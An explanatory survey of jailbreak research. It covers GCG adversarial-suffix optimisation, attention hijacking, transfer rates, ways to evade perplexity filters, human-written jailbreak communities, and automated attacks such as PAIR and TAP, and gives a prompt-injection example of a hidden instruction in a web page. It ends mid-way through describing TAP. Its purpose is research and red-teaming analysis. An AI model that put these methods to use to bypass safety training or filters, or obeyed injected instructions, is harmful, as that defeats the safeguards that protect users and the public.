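# Token-level and prompt-level jailbreak attacks: why each falls short, and what combining scenarios with rephrasing achieves

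## What is a jailbreak, and how do token-level and prompt-level attacks differ?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. ChatGPT users have shared jailbreaks on social media since its release, and researchers build them for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find and fix its weaknesses. Most jailbreak attacks are either token-level or prompt-level. A token-level attack searches for a string of text fragments, usually gibberish to people, and adds it to the request. The string is easy to spot and often fails on models other than the one it was built for. A prompt-level attack rewords or reframes the request in readable language, which takes human ingenuity or many rounds of trial and error. Some newer methods try to avoid these problems by placing a reworded request inside an invented scenario.

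### How safety training produces refusals

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) write this probability as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The model generates a reply one token at a time, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

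Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of internet text, gives it many abilities but doesn't teach it to refuse reliably. Developers train it to refuse afterwards, usually through a sequence described in a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025). They first fine-tune the model on a small set of exemplary answers. They then collect human comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The model learns to decline harmful requests if the training data include such requests and the preferred answer is to decline. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and turns it down.

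Safety training leaves most of what a model learned in pre-training intact. It makes a refusal, one of very many possible continuations, the likely one after a harmful request. A jailbreak is an input that makes refusal unlikely again.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak more formally in *Jailbroken*. Let P be a prompt that asks for something the developer has trained the model to avoid. A jailbreak attack submits a modified prompt, P′, to try to get an on-topic answer to P. They classify each response as a refusal, an on-topic answer to P, or unclear, as when a question about bombs gets a description of bath bombs. They do not grade answers for accuracy or usefulness, because they are studying refusal.

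Prompt injection is a different attack, although people often confuse the two names. Willison (2024) complained of this in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". In the form most relevant here, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about bread, and the page contains a hidden line telling AI systems to praise a certain brand of flour. If the summary praises the flour, the injection has worked, even though the praise is harmless and the model had no refusal to overcome. The victim is the user and the attacker is whoever wrote the page, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker and has to get past the model's safety training.

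Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap somewhat. Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024) sort attacks by their aim in *SoK*, so they also recognise direct prompt injection, in which the user types the overriding instruction. NIST treats jailbreaking as one kind of direct prompting attack and puts indirect prompt injection, which arrives through outside sources, in a separate class. An instruction planted in an outside source can also contain a jailbreak.

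Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. NIST likens this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes text from a web form as a command. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against relying on that comparison because language models do not distinguish data from instructions. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls such systems "inherently confusable" and emphasizes ordinary software limits on what they can do more than keeping malicious text out.

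### Access, transfer and hidden states

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can inspect its internal calculations. Anyone has this access if the developer publishes the weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as a chatbot customer does.

An attack built on one model may also work on another, which researchers call transfer. Zou and colleagues optimised their strings on small open models and then tried them on commercial chatbots. At least one string worked for 86.6% of 388 test requests on GPT-3.5, but for only 2.1% on Claude 2.

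White-box access also opens up the hidden states. As a model processes a text, each layer represents each token by a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and that vector is the hidden state at that layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in these vectors. They took 13 open chat models of between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each, and subtracted one average from the other:

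r = (mean hidden state on harmful instructions) − (mean hidden state on harmless instructions)

They repeated the subtraction at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's message and the reply. From these candidates they kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set. Its direction is the refusal direction. When they erased the component of every hidden state along this direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the vector caused refusals, even of harmless requests. Gemma 7B, which had listed the physical benefits of yoga, now refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

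A single direction is too simple to explain refusal in general. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals as well as requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the sets unrelated to safety. The 2024 account therefore still holds fairly well for jailbreaks.

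*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) still computes the direction as a difference of means, but between prompts the model refused and prompts it did not. This contrast captures refusal more directly than one between harmful and harmless prompts. An attacker who can read hidden states can use such a direction to estimate how close an input is to being refused before the model writes a word.

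### Attack success rate, judges and request sets

Studies of jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, or ASR. In its simplest form:

ASR = (requests on which at least one permitted attempt succeeds) ÷ (requests tested) × 100%

If a researcher tests ten requests and the attack succeeds on seven, the ASR is 70%, whether those seven took one attempt each or fifty, as long as the test allowed fifty. But definitions vary. Mazeika and colleagues divide successful test cases by all test cases, so a failed attempt lowers the figure even if another attempt at the same request works.

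A judge, which may be a person, a list of rules or another model, decides what counts as a success. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) define the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. To choose one, they had three expert annotators label 100 pairs of prompts and responses, then compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 88% of the pairs. Llama Guard, an open model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, agreed on 76%; it wrongly flagged 7% of the responses that were not jailbreaks and missed 47% of those that were. The researchers still chose Llama Guard, partly because anyone can rerun an open model and partly because they preferred undercounting jailbreaks to labeling harmless answers as jailbreaks.

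Judges also need a standard for what counts as success. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the code it wrote contains errors, because they want to measure the safeguard separately from the model's competence. A high ASR by this standard shows that refusals failed, but it doesn't measure how useful the answers would be.

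Two sets of requests recur throughout this literature. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench with their attack. Half of it is 500 harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long, which the attacker must get the model to reproduce exactly. The other half is 500 harmful behaviours, phrased as instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply. The subjects include threats, discrimination, misinformation, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal advice.

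HarmBench followed in 2024 with 510 behaviours in seven subject categories. Of these, 200 are "standard" requests, short and self-contained like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 refer to an accompanying passage of context, and 110 come with an image. The contextual requests were meant to be harder to satisfy with a Google search than those in older sets. When a member of the HarmBench team tried searching for 20 sampled requests from each set, the search satisfied half of the AdvBench sample and none of the contextual sample. Many studies still use only short, self-contained text requests, and the old sets remain in use. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, October 2026) uses 50 behaviours from each.

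### Two levels of attack

Token-level and prompt-level attacks differ in what the attacker varies. In a token-level attack, a program inserts and swaps individual tokens and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to complying. In a prompt-level attack, a person or a program works on the prompt's meaning by varying who is asking, for what purpose, and in what words.

If a model refused the harmless request "How do I fold a paper aeroplane?", Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), would leave the sentence unchanged and append an adversarial suffix, which was 20 tokens long in their main comparisons. The suffix might contain half a word, two brackets, a scrap of programming code, a surname and an exclamation mark, because the search selects tokens that make an agreeable opening to the reply more probable, regardless of sense or grammar.

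A prompt-level attack on the same request might describe a museum preparing a leaflet on playground pastimes of the 1950s, and ask for a paragraph on how children turned a sheet of paper into a glider. The museum is the scenario, and the talk of gliders is a rephrasing, which should keep the request's meaning while making its purpose less apparent. The prompt reads as ordinary English, with no odd-looking suffix for a filter to remove.

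The access an attacker needs tends to depend on the method. GCG uses gradients to estimate how changing a token would change the model's output, and computing them requires the model's weights. In PAIR, the prompt-level method of Chao and colleagues, an attacker language model writes a prompt and revises it using the target's reply and the judge's verdict. This requires only the ability to query the target. *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes token-level attacks as typically white-box and prompt-level attacks as generally black-box. But token-level attacks don't always need the target's weights. An attacker can reuse a finished suffix on a closed model, and Najmuldeen and Mousavi note that some token-level searches use queries instead of gradients.

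Researchers disagree about how to classify PAIR and AutoDAN. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of prompts, varies their paragraphs and sentences, and breeds new prompts from the most successful. Wang and colleagues, whose own method, AGILE, combines an invented scenario with token-by-token editing, classify both as prompt-level attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an August 2026 audit of defences, classifies both as token-level attacks, along with GCG, arguing that all three produce statistically unusual strings with the adversarial content concentrated in a small region. The audit reserves the word "semantic" for prompts that read as fluent language and contain no short span whose removal would make the attack fail.

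The audit's grouping is hard to defend for PAIR. As evidence of unusual text, the audit reports that nearly 90% of strings score above 1,000 on perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model), but this figure covers only GCG. PAIR's prompts are readable prose written by a language model, and many of them seem to meet the audit's own definition of semantic. If attacks are classified by what the search varies, both disputed methods are prompt-level.

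Whether AutoDAN is classed as token-level or prompt-level can change which type of attack looks more successful. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, AutoDAN reached an ASR of 68.5%, GCG 35%, and ReNeLLM, an earlier method that rewrites requests and nests them in scenarios, 43.5%. If AutoDAN is counted as prompt-level, the best existing prompt-level attack had nearly twice the ASR of the best token-level one, but if it is counted as token-level, the best token-level attack comes out ahead.

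## How do token-level attacks work, and why are their suffixes unreadable and hard to reuse?

Most research on token-level attacks builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. GCG starts with a placeholder suffix, such as 20 exclamation marks, and changes it one token at a time until the model is likely to comply with the request. The finished suffix often works on other requests to the same model. It also works on some other models, but usually fails on recent ones from other developers.

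### What the search aims for

GCG targets the first few words of the reply. If the request is for help folding a paper aeroplane, the target might be "Sure, here is how to fold a paper aeroplane". A model that begins this way will probably go on to give the instructions, since a refusal rarely follows such a sentence.

Zou and colleagues chose a target that repeats the request because this keeps the reply on topic. If the target were only the word "Sure", a suffix could produce it by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. A complete answer would also be a poor target, because most requests have many acceptable answers, and a suffix fitted to one of them would be of little use for the next request.

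The search tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −log p(target opening | request and suffix)

The opening's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. Suppose a safety-trained model gives "Sure", the first of ten tokens in the opening, a probability of 1 in 1,000 and, once "Sure" is in place, gives each of the other nine a probability of 9 in 10. With natural logarithms, the first token contributes 6.9 to the loss and the other nine together contribute 0.9, so most of the model's resistance is in the first token. A suffix that raises the probability of "Sure" to 1 in 2 cuts the total loss from 7.9 to 1.6.

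### How gradients shorten the search

The search has to replace whole tokens, because a token can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token replacements. Testing them all would mean running the model that many times to change one token.

GCG uses gradients to avoid most of this work. It represents the token at each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the current token and 0 for every other. The gradient estimates how the loss would respond to a small increase in any of these numbers. Replacing a token is a large change, so the estimate is rough, and GCG uses it only to make a shortlist. In the main experiments, it shortlisted the 256 most promising tokens for each position, drew 512 replacements at random from the shortlists, ran the model on each, and kept the one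 with the lowest measured loss. It did this 500 times, for a total of about 256,000 trial runs.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost identically, except that it chose one position at each step and tested replacements only there, while GCG tests them at all positions. This change raised the success rate from 3% to 57% when the task was to make Llama-2-7B-Chat reproduce an exact harmful string.

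To make a suffix that works on many requests, the researchers added up the losses for 25 of them and searched for one string that lowered the total. They introduced each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A suffix made this way for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. The search can also add up losses across several models to look for a suffix that transfers to other models.

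Many variants of GCG have followed. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists versions that change several tokens at once, carry over momentum from earlier steps, or add a term for the model's attention. The paper also introduces T-GCG, which occasionally accepts a worse suffix so that the search can escape a dead end. When GPT-4o judged the replies, T-GCG did about as well as ordinary GCG.

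Gradients may matter less to GCG than its name suggests. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) replaced the gradient shortlist with random proposals and left the rest of the method unchanged. The attack succeeded about 33% of the time with random proposals and about 25% with gradients. This suggests that much of GCG's strength comes from trying many replacements and keeping the best. However, the test covered only prompt injections on one small model, Qwen3-4B, so the result may not hold for jailbreaks.

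### Why the suffixes are gibberish

*A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out that neither GCG nor the paper's own variant, ATLA, has a term for fluency in its loss. If replacing a verb with a bracket lowers the loss slightly more than replacing it with another verb, GCG keeps the bracket. Nearly all possible strings of 20 tokens are nonsense, so a search that ignores readability will almost always produce an unreadable suffix.

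Some suffixes still contain readable fragments. Zou and colleagues found one with a nearly grammatical instruction about how the reply should begin, which is roughly what the search optimizes for. The search started from an arbitrary string and reached the instruction only because it worked. Other suffixes had much less structure.

Researchers usually measure this unreadability by perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, use the standard definition for a text of t tokens:

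PPL = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ) ]

A text's perplexity is 10 if a language model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, and 1,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1 in 1,000. The average is geometric, so a text that alternates between the two probabilities has a perplexity of 100. Like perplexity, GCG's loss is computed from negative log probabilities, but only those of the tokens in the reply. The search therefore makes the reply more probable without limiting the perplexity of the prompt.

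Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and collected 1,407 prompts with suffixes for 67 harmful requests. They measured each prompt's perplexity with GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, and nearly 90% scored above 1,000. They included prompts whether or not the attack had worked, so the figure describes GCG's output in general.

Perplexity is only a proxy for readability. Some ordinary prompts in the same study scored ten times higher than the attacks, including very short phrases and prompts containing code, mathematics or languages other than English. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), doubling the last letter of "This film is good" raises its perplexity under GPT-2 from 137 to 1,045, though any reader would understand both versions. Low scores can also mislead. Some of Alon and Kamfonas's prompts scored below 18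 because they still ended in the original row of exclamation marks, and after a few exclamation marks another one is easy to predict.

### What a suffix does inside the model

Software wraps each message to a chat model in formatting tokens, the last few of which sit between the message and the reply. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced the effect of GCG suffixes to those tokens. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each optimised for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

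Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the researchers could test a route by blocking it. When they stopped the formatting tokens from drawing on the suffix, previously successful jailbreaks consistently failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes had this effect only occasionally. In the reverse test, they copied the attention outputs at the formatting tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, and in most cases the model then complied.

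GCG suffixes do more than get the model to begin its reply with "Sure", which is all the loss rewards. When the researchers wrote that opening into the reply themselves, the suffixes still raised the success rate. For most suffixes, blocking the same route still defeated more than 60% of the attacks.

To measure the suffix's influence, the researchers looked at the last formatting token before the reply. In each layer, attention adds a vector to that token's hidden state, and this vector is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens. The suffix's dominance score is:

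D = ⟨suffix's contribution, total⟩ ÷ ‖total‖²

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a hand-written jailbreak instruction, while the harmful request's contribution nearly disappeared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this attention hijacking. Where the reply begins, little trace of the request remains to trigger a refusal. The model can still answer the request, presumably because the reply's tokens can draw on it directly.

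Suffixes with stronger hijacking also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between hijacking strength and generality was a moderate 0.55 in the layer where the link was clearest, so hijacking explains only part of why some suffixes are more general than others.

The finding also led to a defence. As the model generated its reply, the researchers reduced the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the formatting tokens to a tenth of their strength. They tested this on 1,500 GCG prompts that had succeeded about 60% of the time. Success fell by more than half on every model, to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two percentage points at most. However, these suffixes came from searches against the undefended models, so an attacker who searched against the defended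 model might do better.

Attention hijacking doesn't explain every token-level attack. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG to optimise tokens placed before the request. When these prefixes succeeded, the request still received more attention than the prefix in most layers, and the prefix received more mainly in early layers. The two studies measured attention differently, though, with Eddoubi and colleagues averaging attention weights over the opening of the reply and Ben-Tov and colleagues measuring contributions just before it. Even so, a defence designed around suffixes may miss similar gibberish at the front of a prompt.

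### Whether suffixes transfer

The best-known transfer results are still those of Zou and colleagues, who built their suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco. They allowed several attempts per request when measuring their headline success rates, such as the 86.6% on GPT-3.5.

| Target | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
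| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Three of the four suffixes were short, and the fourth was a long one made by joining them. Used alone, the long suffix reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the prompt and returned a request for clarification.

GPT-3.5 was probably an unusually easy target for suffixes built on Vicuna, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses, making it something like a copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that in image recognition, attacks transfer much better between a model and its imitation than between unrelated models. They also found signs of overfitting. The loss on the source models fell throughout the search, but transfer to the commercial models rose for the first half and then declined.

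Transfer is also uneven among open models. Eddoubi and colleagues built prefixes and suffixes on each of five models with about seven billion parameters and tested them on the other four. Strings built on other models succeeded on 52% to 73% of requests to Vicuna, but on at most 1% of requests to Llama 2, which is equally old. Strings built directly on Llama 2 worked about 40% of the time. So transfer can be weak on older models too, and the high early figures depended heavily on the choice of target.

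In June 2026 Hofer and colleagues tested newer targets, using prompt injection against AI agents rather than jailbreaks. The agents read emails and files, made bank payments and booked travel in a simulated environment, and the attacker hid an instruction in material the agent would read. GCG added 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it. The researchers optimised these strings on Qwen3-4B, then tried them unchanged on seven other models.

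The strings succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time on three larger Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, strings optimised to work across many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time, and strings made for a single task succeeded 1.9% of the time. If anything, these rates overstate GCG's success, since the researchers tested only cases in which the attack had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B.

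The two studies differ in too many ways for the fall from 86.6% to below 2% to measure three years' progress. In 2023, any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success, and it could come from any of four suffixes. In 2026, the agent had to carry out the attacker's action, software checked whether it had, and every run counted separately. The newer strings also came from only one source model, rather than two to four at once, which probably made them transfer less well. A model can also resist injected instructions without being any better at refusing its own user's harmful requests. Still, the later study is evidence against assuming that a suffix from a small open model will work on a leading commercial one.

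### What predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't. They used four open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. For every model, they optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tested each of the 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model.

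The best predictor overall was what they call suffix push. If r is the model's refusal direction, a is the hidden state at the end of the request, and a′ is the hidden state there once the suffix is added, then:

push = ⟨a, r⟩ − ⟨a′, r⟩

A suffix has a large push when it moves the model's internal state far from refusal. Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by about 37 on Llama 2, with the other measured properties at their averages. On Vicuna, the request mattered more than the suffix. Requests whose hidden states already lay far along the refusal direction were much harder to jailbreak.

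Whether a suffix made for one request worked on another depended little on how similar the requests were. Similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation on every model, and some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. This fits the evidence on hijacking, because if a suffix works by drowning out the request, the subject of the request shouldn't make much difference.

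These results concern transfer between requests on one model. The study provides much less evidence about transfer between models because it analysed only one pair in detail. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen2.5 than Qwen2.5's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Push again predicted success for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, but there were too few successes in the other direction to find any pattern.

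The researchers also tested whether push causes success by adding a reward for it to GCG's loss. On Llama 3.2, the success rate rose as predicted, but only from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, and it fell below 1.4% when the reward was too strong. Computing the reward requires the model's hidden states, which an attacker can't access in a closed model. A search on a small open model can measure push only on that model, which may be one reason its suffixes fail on others.

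Suffixes are also fragile. According to *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red teaming, a defence that adds random noise to the prompt reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. Suffixes can also fail because an attacker searches over tokens but has to send text, which the receiving system may divide into different tokens. Hofer and colleagues discarded every candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back, but that check covers only the source model's tokeniser.

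### Model size and token position

Attackers would rely less on transfer if GCG worked well when run directly on large open models. In tests by Tan and colleagues, with GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that larger models are harder to attack, probably because the search gets stuck more easily.

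A comparison of three models can't establish this. The models come from different developers and had different safety training, and only GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers. The search was also short, with 200 steps of 100 candidates each, less than a tenth of the trials in the original experiments. A weak search might fail first on the hardest model, whatever makes that model hard to attack. GCG's success rate on GPT-OSS-20B was higher, at 12.3%, when the harmful requests asked for code.

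Other evidence suggests that size isn't the main factor. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ran GCG on ten open models. It succeeded on 1% of requests to Llama-3.2-1B and 24% of requests to the larger Llama-3.2-3B. The 1% is far below the 39.9% that Tan and colleagues report for the same 1B model. Boreiko and colleagues gave every model a system prompt that told it to be safe, and they used different requests and a different judge. If these choices can change the result this much on one model, we can't conclude much about size from comparing three models.

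The position of the added tokens also affects how often the attack succeeds. When Eddoubi and colleagues optimised and tested strings on the same model, prefixes succeeded more often than suffixes on Qwen2.5-7B (60% against 45%) but less often on Mistral-7B (71% against 94%). They then moved each finished string to the other end of the prompt and counted a success if either position worked. The success rate for prefixes optimised on Vicuna rose from 83% to 99%. The largest gain, from 24% to 73%, came from suffixes optimised on Llama 2 and tested on Vicuna. They argue that tests with a fixed position underestimate the risk. That is fair, but trying both positions also gives the attacker two attempts, and any second attempt might have produced part of the gain.

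### Attempts to make the text readable

One way to make the suffixes less like gibberish is to add a perplexity penalty to the attack's loss. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tried this and found that GCG struggled to lower perplexity and still jailbreak the model. At the heaviest penalty that left the attack effective, the prompts nearly always passed a filter that checked their overall perplexity. Only 20% passed a filter that checked one short stretch at a time, because ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt could no longer offset the gibberish.

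Boreiko and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they built the limit into the search. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text, and used the counts to compute a simple kind of perplexity over every eight-token stretch. They set the limit so that 99.9% of real text would pass, then restricted GCG to replacements within it. GCG's average success rate across ten models fell only from 28% to 24%, still above the 13% for PAIR, which writes readable prompts. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the 2023 study used weak attacks and so gave a false sense of security.

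The difference also reflects how permissive their limit is. It has to allow almost everything people type, including code and Reddit slang, and it checks only neighbouring pairs. A string such as "of the same as a good for the" is meaningless even though every pair in it is common. Passing this test lowered GCG's success rate by four percentage points but didn't make its suffixes readable.

An attacker can even push perplexity below that of normal writing. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tests defences using a harmless stand-in for dangerous content, the word "purple", which the model must never output. Ordinary GCG suffixes had such high perplexity that a filter separated them perfectly from natural prompts. After the researchers optimised suffixes against the filter, the prompts had much lower perplexity than natural ones. Getting a model to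 output one word is easier than getting a detailed answer, so the result is a better test of the filter than of how well GCG works when it must evade one.

Other methods produce fluent text from the start. An early one adds a readability term to a gradient search. It is also called AutoDAN but is separate from the genetic algorithm of that name. AdvPrompter trains a second language model to write the suffixes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) object in *Deciphering the Chaos* that this AutoDAN needs careful tuning to balance its two goals and that AdvPrompter needs extra training. *GASP* (2024) also generates fluent suffixes, which have low perplexity according to several scoring models. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), suffixes made under a fluency constraint have a median perplexity of 23, between 1,000 and 10,000 times lower than GCG's. Fluency helps against a filter that checks the prompt,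 but it made no difference to a filter that checked the replies, which blocked between 52% and 56% of them whichever kind of suffix was used.

Li and colleagues leave the GCG search unchanged and rewrite its output. They observed that garbled suffixes carry some meaning. In one case, the model's replies included a promise to explain a country named in the suffix, and in another they took on a tone that the suffix mentioned. The researchers had a language model guess what a suffix meant and then write the request and suffix together as a normal paragraph. This lowered average perplexity from about 2,000 to about 14. With up to ten queries per request, the rewritten prompts succeeded on 81.8% of HarmBench requests, averaged over seven commercial models of the time from the GPT and Claude 3 series.

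The best set of rewritten prompts beat the garbled originals by 45.5 percentage points on a group of GPT models. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the suffixes contain useful information that other models fail to use when it is written as gibberish. But the comparison can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of having a capable language model write ten new prompts. Rewriting also makes the results harder to interpret than GCG's. A GCG suffix leaves the request intact, so a compliant reply answers the original question, whereas a paraphrase may have changed the question.

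## Why do prompt-level attacks cost so much effort, and what does automation change?

Inventing a prompt-level attack that works takes trial and error, but anyone can then copy it. Chao and colleagues, who created PAIR, are referring to the work of invention when they call these attacks "labor-intensive and non-scalable". *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studies human-written jailbreaks partly because attackers need fewer resources to use them than to use optimised ones. Automation hands most of the trial and error to language models, although people still write the instructions on what to try.

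Many human-written jailbreaks take little effort to reuse because they have two separable parts, which Piet and colleagues call the exploit and the payload. The exploit is the text meant to get past the refusal, and the payload is the request. Someone with a working exploit can replace a question about paper aeroplanes with one about kites and change nothing else.

### Where human-written jailbreaks come from

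Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared through Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. They averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the other prompts.

Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active refined and shared 36 over 250 days.

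Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and found 131 families. About nine in ten had fewer than nine members, and these small families typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people spread and vary a prompt once it proves effective, and that the rest soon disappear. The effort behind a famous jailbreak therefore includes many other people's failed attempts, which someone who copies it doesn't have to repeat.

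### How long they keep working

Popularity also makes a prompt easier for developers to find. Some Discord users asked others not to post their jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection.

Shen and colleagues tested how well the prompts lasted by trying five from each of the 11 largest families with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy prohibited. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 68.5% of attempts succeeded. The success rate was almost the same in June but dropped to 10.3% on the November version. The best single prompt's success rate fell from 99.8% to 47.7%.

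GPT-3.5 had become stricter about the jailbreak prompts, but not about the questions themselves. When asked directly, it answered about 41% of the questions in both March and November, largely because it had never refused much on subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice. But the November version refused even to add 1 and 1 if the question came inside one of the jailbreak prompts that no longer worked. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised these prompts. Automatic rewording raised the average success rate again, to between 27% and 39% depending on the method, so the safeguard seems to have depended partly on exact wording.

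A well-known jailbreak can succeed less often on later models than asking the prohibited question directly. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 prohibited questions. With Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, three of the most popular human-written prompts succeeded on no more than 2% of the questions, whereas asking directly succeeded on 39%.

Human-written jailbreaks change slowly. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A detector retrained every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, missed 0.3% of jailbreaks overall and wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests. This suggests that most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. However, the researchers drew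 many examples from a public website in proportion to users' votes, so the data probably underrepresent prompts that people kept private.

### How automated methods search

In PAIR, an attacker model replaces the person inventing prompts. After each failed attempt, it assesses what to improve before writing another prompt. The attacker keeps the full history of attempts but sends each prompt to the target in a new conversation.

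Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these searches in parallel for each request, with up to three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries. They found that PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second attempt. Searches of more than 50 rounds did worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. PAIR's success therefore comes more from trying many different openings than from improving any one of them.

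Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR into a tree search called TAP. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, meaning that it keeps a limited number of the best candidates after each round. A round of TAP has four steps:

1. The attacker writes four variations of each surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model discards variations that no longer ask for what the original request asked for.
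3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10.
4. If no answer scores 10, which counts as a success, the ten best prompts go on to the next round.

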